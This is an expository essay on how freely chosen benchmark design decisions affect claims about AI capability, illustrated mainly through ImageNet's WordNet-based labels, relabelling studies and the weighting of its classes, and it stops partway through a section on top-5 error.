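# How Arbitrary Early Design Choices in Benchmarks Shape Later Claims about AI Capability

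## What a benchmark is made of and which of its parts are chosen freely

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The items may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or faulty programs to repair. The result is usually one number, such as the share of items a system gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations.

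Benchmarks became a normal way to judge AI research in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had funded research that promised much and produced little. DARPA responded by setting narrow problems, publishing data for them, and scoring every entrant on data they had not seen. Benchmarks began as a way to avoid broad claims about intelligence, but, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, researchers now use them to support such claims. A precise measure of performance on a narrow problem may be poor evidence for a claim that broad.

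A benchmark removes one source of arbitrariness. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts it with the Turing test, in which a human judge converses with a machine and decides whether it passes for a person. That verdict depends heavily on the judge, whereas a benchmark applies the same rule to every system. But people still exercise judgement earlier, when they design the benchmark.

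### From an ability to a number

The first machine-learning benchmark is small enough that we can examine every part of it. According to the history in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky designed a scanner at Bell Labs in 1959 so they could compare methods for reading characters by machine.

Character recognition was their construct, the ability or property that a benchmark is meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adopts psychology's definition of a construct as something theoretical that nobody can observe directly. A designer therefore has to argue that the chosen task represents the construct. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found such an argument for only 53.4% of the language-model benchmarks it covered.

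The next part of a benchmark is its label taxonomy, the list of permitted answers and the relations among them. Highleyman and Kamentsky allowed 36 answers, the 26 capital letters and the 10 digits. Even this short list required decisions. It leaves out lowercase letters and separates the letter O from the digit 0, though a hand-drawn ring may be either.

Next, someone has to collect the items. Fifty people supplied the characters, giving 1,800 images, and the scanner reduced each one to a 12 by 12 grid of black or white points for storage on punch cards. The choice of items can change a score substantially. One example comes from tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give way to a user's opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a mildly worded contrary opinion has an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model is close to undecided than on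 questions where it is certain. The same model will therefore score as more sycophantic on a test with many borderline questions.

Each item also needs a recorded correct answer. This is easy to supply for a letter that somebody has just written out, but when the item is a photograph from the web, as in the ImageNet collection, somebody must decide afterwards what it shows.

Highleyman mailed the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe tuned his method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10, possibly the first time anyone separated training data from test data in this way. If he had shuffled all the images together before splitting them, his program would have trained on handwriting from every writer in the test set, and the task would probably have been easier.

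The designer must also decide what form an answer takes and how to score it. Here a program named one character per image, and researchers reported the share of errors. Other tests offer multiple-choice options or use a second model to grade free text. A scoring rule can give the same score to behaviors that a reader would want to distinguish. The usual sycophancy score is the rate at which a model changes its answer under pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* points out that a model that rightly corrects itself therefore scores the same as one that gives in.

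The last step is to compare results. Bledsoe's method misread about 60% of the test characters. Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation kept Bledsoe's division of the data, and his method misread 41.7%. The method of John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute misread 31.7%. They also informally tested people on the characters, and those people misread 15.7%, which gives a human baseline, the score of people on the same test.

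On the digits alone, their program misread only 12%. This doesn't show that it reads better than people, whose error rate was 15.7%, because they were tested on all thirty-six characters and the program on only ten. Human baselines also depend on who takes the test. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), even large international school studies such as PISA and TIMSS under-represent the world's variety in education. "Human-level" may therefore mean the level of a rather particular group.

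### Harmless, consequential and outdated choices

Benchmark designers could have done nearly every step above differently, which is not in itself a criticism. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "arbitrary" in its legal sense, to describe a decision left to someone's discretion, and many such decisions do no harm.

Temperature is the standard example. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. But a fixed formula (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and every statement about which of two objects is hotter remains true after the conversion. Reporting 31.7% errors or 68.3% correct answers is the same kind of choice, and any fixed convention works if everyone keeps to it.

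Other choices are just as free, but the conclusion depends on them. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, on 18 data sets, and varied four decisions that its designers might reasonably have made otherwise:

- which data sets to include (9 options);
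- which measure of accuracy to use (2);
- how to fill in results where a method had failed to run (4);
- how to combine results across data sets (4).

That gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of one study. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version. A reference method that ignores everything known about the individual patient ranked as high as third. Some of this spread is probably noise, because several options kept only eight to ten data sets. The four decisions affected the rankings very unequally, with the accuracy measure and the selection of data sets mattering most and the rule for filling in failed runs least.

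Intuition is a poor guide to which choices are harmless. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten language models as judges, or graders of text. Lowering their reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency, although one would expect a judge that reasons for longer to grade better or more strictly. The choice of judge model was the largest source of variation.

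A reasonable choice can also become outdated. A grid of 12 by 12 points suited the punch cards of 1959, but Munson, Duda and Hart later concluded that character recognition needed at least 20 by 20, since people could not read many of the images. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1998, became too easy. In early 1999 a simple linear method still misread 12% of its digits and the best method 0.7%, so the test separated good methods from poor ones. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and the few remaining errors are little help in judging which method is better.

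### A score has two inputs

All of this fits into one piece of notation. Write a score as S(m, d), where m is the model and d the design of the test. For a simple accuracy score,

S(m, d) = (1/n) × Σ s(m(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of items, xᵢ is one item, yᵢ its recorded answer, m(xᵢ) the model's answer, and s the scoring rule, which gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Only m belongs to the model. The designer supplies the rest.

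If the items are a large random sample and the model has not adapted to them, statistics can justify using the score to estimate how the model would do on further items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalisation inference, and it keeps d fixed. A claim about the construct needs more justification, because other people could have tested the same construct with a different d.

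Call a design defensible if a competent designer could have justified it for the same construct. A claim is then robust only if it holds for every defensible design. Three sorts of claim behave differently under this test:

- A **level claim** gives a system's score: S(m, d) is 80%.
- A **ranking claim** puts one system above another: S(A, d) is greater than S(B, d).
- A **threshold claim** places a system above or below a set line: S(m, d) is at least 75%.

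Suppose that two models, A and B, answer 100 questions in their own words. Design 1 accepts only the exact wording of the recorded answer, while design 2 accepts any correct wording. Both designs are defensible. The table shows two cases for design 2. In the first, both models gain 10 points from the looser rule. In the second, B, which paraphrases more, gains 18.

| | Design 1 | Design 2, equal gains | Design 2, unequal gains |
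|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| Leader | A | A | B |
| At or above 75 | neither | A | both |

When both models gain equally, their scores change but their ranking doesn't, because the gap between them stays the same. The ranking flips when B's extra gain exceeds A's original lead, here 8 points against 6. Rankings therefore tend to be more stable than score levels, and the least stable rankings are those between models with close scores. The threshold claim changes in both cases because the threshold stayed at 75 while the scores rose past it. A human baseline is also a fixed threshold if testers reuse the old human score with a new design. If they retest people under the new design, "better than humans" becomes a ranking claim, and a shift common to models and people can cancel.

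The hard part is deciding which designs are defensible. Social scientists face the same problem in multiverse analysis, where they repeat a study under many reasonable combinations of choices. Linde and colleagues warn that an analyst can make any finding look fragile by including poor designs, or solid by including a million near-copies of one design. Critics brought the first charge against an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations. Following Del Giudice and Gangestad, Linde and colleagues recommend varying a choice freely only where the options are equally good, dropping options that are plainly worse, and analysing doubtful cases separately. They report struggling to apply this rule to a case of their own. People can therefore still disagree about which designs are defensible, but they can at least do so publicly.

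*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) adapted nine published tests of how persuasive a language model is and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on two tests and came last on another. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chance variation in the items cannot explain this low correlation, because the two halves of each test's items gave similar results. Part of the disagreement comes from counting a refusal to persuade as a zero, since leaving refusals out raised the average correlation to 0.34.

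One could answer that the nine tests measure different constructs. The philosopher Brian Ellis proposed that procedures measure the same quantity when they always put objects in the same order (*Notes to Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and by that criterion these tests do not measure one thing. The level of agreement between tests also suggests different constructs. The five tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed at all (0.03), though Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this split as only indicative because there were so few tests. Whether or not the tests share a construct, "A is more persuasive than B" is not a robust claim until somebody specifies the kind of persuasion.

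### Does a design contain a theory?

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a benchmark's design choices also commit its designer to a theory of the ability being tested, even if the designer never states one. The designer must specify what would count as evidence of the ability and what would show its absence. For instance, a test that rewards answers for resembling a set of human answers treats the ability as producing such resemblance.

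Kalaitzidis argues that readers then take success on the test as evidence of the wider ability, which assumes that performance transfers. Developers optimise for the test, and over time the field's idea of the ability shrinks to what the test can detect. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Goodhart's law describes a measure drifting away from a stable goal, but in the trap the goal moves too, so nobody notices a gap.

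Kalaitzidis's worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own from the world. They suggest measuring how many trials a system needs to learn a new task compared with a person, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's command of language. Both tests record only the outcome. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass them without any live feedback from its surroundings, although such feedback is central to one of the theories of learning the proposal draws on. He suggests cutting off the feedback during the test to see whether learning suffers.

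Every measurement needs some convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is undisputed for choices such as metre or inch. A commitment is therefore not a defect in itself. This point is a weaker answer to Kalaitzidis, who objects to commitments that nobody examines. Inches can be converted into metres, but no formula converts the number of trials a system needs into its dependence on feedback, so the choice between those two tests matters.

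Kalaitzidis's own case has weak points. He grants that his proposed audit works only for claims about the mechanism behind an ability, but many claims about AI concern behaviour. For example, a system that finds a software flaw by an unexpected route has still shown that it can find the flaw. His account of shrinking concepts also rests on argument and a single worked case. He says his method should be rejected if its tests predict behaviour in new conditions no better than ordinary benchmarks do, but he doesn't report such a comparison.

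Even so, the argument shows that the robustness test has a limit. Varying d can reveal that a claim depends on an assumption only if some defensible design doesn't make that assumption. If every designer in a field shares the assumption, a claim can hold across all their designs and still depend on it.

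## Label taxonomies: how WordNet's word senses became ImageNet's correct answers

For more than a decade, researchers have compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its labels come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so a classifier gets credit for recognising an object only if its answer matches the WordNet category assigned to the photograph.

### Why a dictionary supplied the classes

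Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building WordNet by hand in 1985, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that WordNet treats as naming one concept, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh". Each synset has a short definition. A word with two meanings appears in two synsets, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate concepts. "Is a" relations, such as "a coffee table is a table", arrange the synsets in a tree.

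The computer scientists who started ImageNet at Princeton needed a list of things to collect pictures of. Yang and colleagues, who include two of those scientists, call WordNet "a natural answer". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, gave more specific reasons. WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, while some rival datasets had about 200 categories. It also separates the different meanings of a word. In another dataset of the time, built from a game in which players typed whatever words occurred to them, "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. Players also preferred moderately general words, such as "bird" rather than "sparrow" or "vertebrate". WordNet's tree includes finer distinctions, and ImageNet soon had pictures for 147 categories of dog.

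These reasons make WordNet a defensible choice, but they mostly concern words. WordNet's builders were separating meanings and did not need to consider whether examples of two meanings would look different in a photograph.

The full ImageNet collection grew to 14 million images of 21,841 concepts. ImageNet-1k, the test fixed in 2012 for the ImageNet challenge, uses 1,000 of those concepts as its classes. Researchers usually report scores on its 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class.

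### From search query to correct answer

ImageNet's makers turned every synset into search queries. They entered its synonyms into several image search engines, and where the definition mentioned a parent concept, they also tried adding that word to the query. WordNet describes a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Every picture these searches returned had "whippet" as its proposed label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the query set this label before anybody had looked at the picture.

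Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was right. To weed out the rest, ImageNet's makers hired more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to go through over 160 million candidate images. A worker saw one synset's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidates, and had to pick out the images that contained such an object, whatever else was in them.

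Because workers disagreed, ImageNet's makers collected several votes per image and varied the number by synset. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each synset, and these votes produced a table for converting votes into confidence. Two yes votes with no dissent meant 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cat images needed more votes. An image entered the collection once its confidence passed a threshold, and it kept the one label it had been collected under.

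Deng and colleagues then had a separate group of people check images from 80 synsets, and reported that 99.7% were correct. A check like this only repeats the original question of whether the proposed label is right, so it cannot show that another class would have fitted better. Checkers who can't tell two species apart will also approve images of one labeled as the other.

Tsipras and colleagues measured how much the missing alternatives matter. They asked new workers the original question about many possible labels for each of 10,000 validation images. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the recorded one. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it. Tsipras and colleagues then showed workers the plausible labels side by side and asked them to choose one for the main object. Workers chose far fewer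 labels this way, which means that much of the confusion came from presenting the labels one at a time. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car", which seem acceptable until one notices that "feather boa" and "school bus" are also on the list.

### Where meanings and pictures come apart

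*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces many of ImageNet-1k's faults to its classes. Two of these are laptop, which WordNet defines as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap, and notebook, which it defines as a small compact portable computer. People now use the two words interchangeably. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images of both classes. It classified 45% of the images labeled laptop as notebooks and 36% as laptops. The usual scoring counts those notebook answers as errors, though few people would call them failures of recognition.

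WordNet correctly distinguishes "sunglasses", which people wear, from "sunglass", a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to light a fire. The two objects look nothing alike, but the distinction was lost at some point between collecting images through search engines and having workers check them. As a result, ImageNet-1k has two classes of sunglasses.

The "tiger cat" class has both problems. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black, so many cats fit both definitions. A second WordNet synset, also called "tiger cat", covers a wildcat of Central and South America, and photographs of wildcats got into the domestic class. Photographs of tigers got in too, although tigers have their own class. OpenCLIP labelled 57% of the "tiger cat" training images as tabbies, 24% as tigers and 7% as tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues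 consider 24% a fair estimate of the share of tigers in the class. This seems reasonable, since the model labelled 99% of the images in the tiger class as tigers.

To prevent overlaps, the challenge's organisers chose the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another in the tree. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) showed that this rule misses overlaps the tree doesn't record. A meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and most tuskers (elephants with long tusks) are African elephants, yet all four are separate classes. Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 overlapping or related classes into 48 groups. Some classes fall inside another, some name a part of another (car wheel and sports car), some are near-synonyms, and some appear together in images, like microphone and stage. OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the rest. The comparison probably overstates the effect of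 the overlaps, because Kisel and colleagues looked for the groups among classes on which another classifier already did badly.

Specialists can determine the correct labels for wild animals, which make up 27% of ImageNet-1k. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 specialists to examine all 269 wild-animal classes. The specialists judged 12.3% of the images to be wrongly labelled, with ties counted in the label's favour. Error rates ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. They also found that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another class and that 11.5% had no clear definition.

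Many of these errors came from ambiguous class names. "Kit fox" is a species, but a kit is also a young fox of any species, and 92% of the images in that class show young foxes of other species. The goldfinch class has the Latin name of the European bird, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. Most of the wrong images in the "leaf beetle" class show other beetles sitting on leaves, including ladybugs, which have their own class.

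The worst case is the black-footed ferret, a rare nocturnal animal. Its synset also lists plain "ferret" as a synonym, and searching for "ferret" returns pictures of pets. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues judged the label correct for one of the 50 validation images (2%) and identified 80% of them as domestic ferrets. The same expert accepted the labels of 32% of the polecat images, 44% of the weasel images and 68% of the mink images. ImageNet-1k has no class for domestic ferrets, and their closest relative on the list is the polecat, so a zoologist who identified the animals accurately would score badly on the black-footed ferret class. A classifier can score well on that class only by learning to label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets.

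ImageNet's validation set contains 29 pairs of images that are identical pixel for pixel but have different labels. A classifier that gives identical images the same label must get at least one image in each pair wrong.

### Several right answers, one recorded

One photograph in the "computer mouse" class also shows a keyboard, a monitor, a desk, a printer and at least seven other things that have ImageNet-1k classes, but only "computer mouse" counts as correct. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of images contain objects from two or more classes. The models they tested scored at least ten percentage points lower on these images than on the others. The difference almost disappeared when they measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label, so the models had been recognising objects in these images about as well as in the others.

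Single labels can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose that an image has k valid labels, of which ImageNet records one. A model that recognises every object, but has no way of knowing which label ImageNet kept, can only guess, and it will be right with probability 1/k. Its expected accuracy on a class of n images is

(1/n) × Σ 1/kᵢ

where kᵢ is the number of valid labels for image i. Beyer and colleagues call this imaginary model an unbiased oracle. To calculate its scores they needed all the valid labels, so they had 19 classifiers propose candidates and narrowed these down. Where the classifiers agreed with ImageNet, they kept the old label. Five people judged each of the remaining 24,889 images, seeing up to eight candidates at once. About 29% of these images turned out to have more than one valid label.

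Desktop computers usually appear with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle scored only 29.9% on that class. Noisy Student, a leading classifier of 2020, scored 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the model had learned biases in the labelling procedure.

Prominence may explain part of the models' advantage over the oracle, which guesses at random. A sensible model names the most prominent object, and that may usually be the one ImageNet recorded. But in 650 of Tsipras and colleagues' 2,156 multi-object images, most annotators chose a main object other than the recorded one, and models still gave the recorded label much more often than chance would predict. For example, people looking at a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet, name the military uniform as the main object, while models answer "pickelhaube". A search for "pickelhaube" returns many pictures with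 uniforms, but a search for "military uniform" returns few with the helmet, so the helmet is a good clue to the query. A model that uses this clue is partly predicting how somebody found the photograph.

This affects claims about progress as well as single scores. Beyer and colleagues divided their classifiers into a weaker and a stronger half by their original scores. Each extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 of a point on the new labels in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger and mostly newer half. Some of this drop is expected, because scores on the new labels were already higher and had less room to rise. Still, a reader who took the gains of around 2020 at face value would have overestimated them. The gains were still real, as Tsipras and colleagues found that people agreed more often with the predictions of the more accurate models, including predictions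 that ImageNet counted as wrong.

### Renaming the classes

The classifiers in those studies had trained on ImageNet's own labels. Many later models are vision-language models such as OpenCLIP, which can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the classes in the test. The model turns the image and every class name into lists of numbers and picks the name whose numbers are closest to the image's, so the wording of WordNet's synsets can affect which class it picks.

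One class is called "sorrel", which WordNet uses here to mean a colour of horse, though most people know sorrel as a plant. Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP scored 0% on this class with the WordNet name and 98% with "common sorrel horse", a name OpenAI had written for its own tests. Scores for "bluetick" and "redbone", two breeds of hound, each rose from 0% to 78% when the word "Coonhound" was added. The model and the images were the same throughout, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first score that OpenCLIP could not recognise a sorrel horse.

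Such large jumps are rare. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, measured the effect over all 1,000 classes for SigLIP 2, a vision-language model from Google. It scored 81.1% with WordNet's names and 83.5% with OpenAI's. That 2.4-point difference is larger than the spread among the four newest vision-language models in their comparison, which scored between 83.0% and 85.0% under one set of names. A claim about such a model's accuracy therefore needs to state the names used, and comparing scores from papers that used different names would be unsafe. Even with shared names, the top-ranked model depends on which images are included. SigLIP 2 led OpenCLIP by 0.6 points on all the validation images, but OpenCLIP led by 0.4 points on the 73% that remained after images with disputed labels were removed.

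Renaming a class can raise a model's score without making the test fairer. When Kisel and colleagues changed "canoe" to "kayak", OpenCLIP's accuracy on the class rose from 48% to 100%, because every validation image in the class shows a kayak. Renaming sorrel had cleared up an ambiguous class name, but this change fitted the name to mislabeled images. They found their new names by trial and error, which makes such fitting easy. Volkov and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 scored 84% on the polecat class with the phrase "a origami polecat" and no higher than 52% with any other phrase. ImageNet-1k has no pictures of origami polecats, and only about a third of its polecat labels are right.

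### Relabelling the images

The alternative is to correct the answers. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 images from 625 of the 1,000 classes. They left out most wild animals, which need expert knowledge to label. Trained annotators recorded every ImageNet-1k object they saw in an image, and the scoring accepted any of these labels and treated pairs such as laptop and notebook as equivalent.

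They then compared three kinds of model: supervised models trained on ImageNet's labels, vision-language models trained on images paired with text, and multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), which are chatbots that also accept images.

| Model | Kind | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 68.7 | 76.7 | +7.9 |
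| GPT-4o | multimodal | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | vision-language | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | supervised | 85.3 | 86.5 | +1.3 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 |

Correcting the labels reduced the lead of EVA-02, the best supervised model, over GPT-4o from 13.7 to 7.7 points. EVA-02 stayed first, but SigLIP 2 overtook EfficientNetV2-XL. Models that had depended less on ImageNet's labels in training gained more from the corrections.

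About 4% of the images contain no object from any ImageNet-1k class, and Kisel and colleagues counted every answer to these as correct, which could have helped to narrow the gap. Leaving those images out changes the gap only slightly, to 8.0 points under the new labels.

Wrong labels explain only part of the remaining gap. On images with a single valid label that matched the original, EVA-02 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o 86.1%, so EVA-02 is better at assigning these 1,000 labels, which it was trained to do. On the 1,894 images to which the annotators gave a single, different label, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 26.8%. Any model that has learned to reproduce ImageNet's mistakes is at a disadvantage on these images, so the scores are a poor measure of general ability. But they suggest that some of EVA-02's original lead came from reproducing those mistakes.

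The number of class names offered mattered even more than the corrections. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the recorded label and three random distractors. It scored 90.7% when the distractors were names that another model tended to confuse with the right answer, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 names. Researchers could therefore report either "near-perfect" recognition or one error in four for the same model, images and answer key.

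In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) extended the work to all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images with no valid class, and that 33.3% of images had more than one valid label. With the corrected labels, multimodal models again gained the most accuracy, between 5 and 6 points, while supervised models gained at most 1.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02 stayed at about 91%. With wild animals included again, the gap between these two models was still 13.7 points after the correction.

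The share of images given more than one label in relabelling projects depends on how closely annotators look. Earlier projects put it between 11% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to having first asked annotators for every visible object. They later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because annotators had been zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide. Relabellers also disagree about the correct labels. When Kisel and colleagues compared earlier corrections in 2024, 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one project, but the projects agreed on all labels for only 33% of the full validation set.

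The new labels may also be circular, because models helped to make them. Annotators could see OpenCLIP's suggestions as they worked, and in a second, unfinished round they see answers from multimodal models. Volkov and colleagues concede that this may influence the annotators. In the 2026 study of 625 classes, annotators looked again at difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from their new labels, and about half the time they adopted that answer or added it to their own. The suggestions were anonymous and many were probably right, but some of the multimodal models' gain could come from annotators deferring to similar models.

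Accepting any valid label also makes the test easier. Volkov and colleagues therefore tried a stricter version, cropping images so that each crop contained exactly one labelled object. All the models they tried lost accuracy, and the order at the top changed. EVA-02 led the largest SigLIP 2 by 2.4 points on whole images but trailed it by 1.1 on the crops. Crops may disadvantage a supervised model that trained on whole photographs, but either design is a defensible way to test object recognition, so the claim that EVA-02 recognises objects better than SigLIP 2 is not robust.

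ImageNet's errors have also spread to other benchmarks. Some later test sets reuse its images and so inherit wrong labels directly. Others gather new images but keep the 1,000 classes or a selection of them, and with the classes come the overlaps. To estimate the errors in this second group, Volkov and colleagues took GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, whose mistakes rarely coincide, and looked only at images where both gave the same answer. On ImageNet-1k, the shared answer was wrong by the new labels in 4.74% of cases. On ImageNetV2, whose makers closely imitated the original procedure, it contradicted the recorded label in 11.15% of 6,801 cases. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess must come from wrong labels:

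(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images

That is a minimum, since it excludes images on which the models disagree. Across six derived sets, the rate of contradiction was 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet-1k rate. The assumption of equal reliability is plausible for ImageNetV2 but much weaker for ImageNet-A, whose makers picked photographs that classifiers get wrong, and for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Two models may well agree on a wrong answer more often on such images.

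### Labels for people

WordNet also has thousands of nouns for people, many of them insults or judgements of character. The full ImageNet adopted 2,832 person categories from it. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe an image of a child in sunglasses whose label includes "failure" and "loser". They trained a classifier on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how it classified them. They argue that every taxonomy is political, and that ImageNet's makers inherited WordNet's politics along with its hierarchy. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) use the texts around ImageNet's creation to argue that it rested on faith in accumulating ever more data, on treating meaning as something to compute, and on keeping the labellers' work out of sight.

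The maintainers had begun their own review in 2018. Yang and colleagues judged 1,593 of the person categories unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 in some contexts. The researchers considered only 158 of the other 1,239 categories visual enough to keep. Nobody can tell from a photograph, for example, that someone is a philanthropist. The images for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A high score on such a category would mean that a model shares the stereotypes of search engines and annotators. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) see a deeper problem that filtering does not solve, which is that the dataset sorts human identity into fixed categories by appearance alone.

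In 2021 the maintainers removed 2,702 person categories from the full ImageNet collection. ImageNet (2021) announced that the removal did not affect the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k. Only three of those classes are person categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

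## Category counts: how the mix of classes decides an average score

ImageNet-1k has about 120 classes for dog breeds and three for people. Even with perfect labels, this mix would affect the results, because skill at telling dog breeds apart raises a model's average score more than it would on a list with fewer dogs.

### How ImageNet-1k got its classes

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge changed its list of 1,000 classes twice, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. In 2010 the organisers picked synsets at random from those ImageNet then covered, and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added a task in which a program also had to mark where the object was, and they changed 321 classes. They removed classes such as "New Zealand beach" because they are hard to draw a box around, and added some for which ImageNet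 already had location data. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with breeds of dog, to test finer distinctions. The list has stayed the same since.

ImageNet (2012) also announced a new side competition, with its own scoring, in which entrants sorted photographs of dogs into 120 breeds. By 2013 this kind of task had moved to a separate challenge, but the dogs stayed in the main test.

Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 dog breeds in the main test, while Hardt and Recht count 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. On either count, dogs make up about 12% of the classes. Hardt and Recht find the reasons for the exact choice of the 1,000 classes "not entirely clear", but they think the dogs are more than a quirk because vision researchers at the time wanted to make progress on problems with many similar classes.

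That aim was defensible, but other aims produced very different lists of classes. PASCAL VOC, the earlier competition that inspired much of ImageNet's design, had 20 classes, with just one for dogs. In 2013 the ImageNet organisers chose 200 classes for a new task, which was to find every object in a picture. They merged species and breeds into everyday categories, so dogs again got one class. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) merged ImageNet's labels into 16 everyday categories to compare people with machines, on the grounds that people naming a picture say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel and colleagues ask whether a dataset with more than 10% dog breeds reflects human experience in general or that of dog owners.

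### How an average weights its categories

Suppose that the items of a test fall into groups, such as animals and objects. If group g has n_g of the n items, and a model gets a share a_g of them right, its overall accuracy is

A = Σ (n_g / n) × a_g

Each group's weight in the average score is its share of the items, even if the designer never considered weights. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, so a group's weight equals its share of the classes. A later study counted 410 classes of organisms, mostly animals, and 590 classes of objects, so their weights are 41% and 59%.

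These weights can decide a comparison. Suppose that a model beats a person by x points on organisms and loses by y points on objects, and let w be the weight of organisms. The model leads overall when

w × x > (1 − w) × y, which means w > y / (x + y)

If one competitor scores higher on both groups of classes, no weighting of those groups can reverse the order. The mix matters when the competitors have different strengths, as people and image classifiers do.

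### The human baseline of 2014

To compensate for recording only one label per image, the organisers let a program make five guesses and counted the image as correct if any of them matched. The resulting measure is called top-5 error:

error = (1/N) × Σ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of images, cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess for image i, and Cᵢ is the recorded label for that image. The function d is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 otherwise, so the minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them matches.

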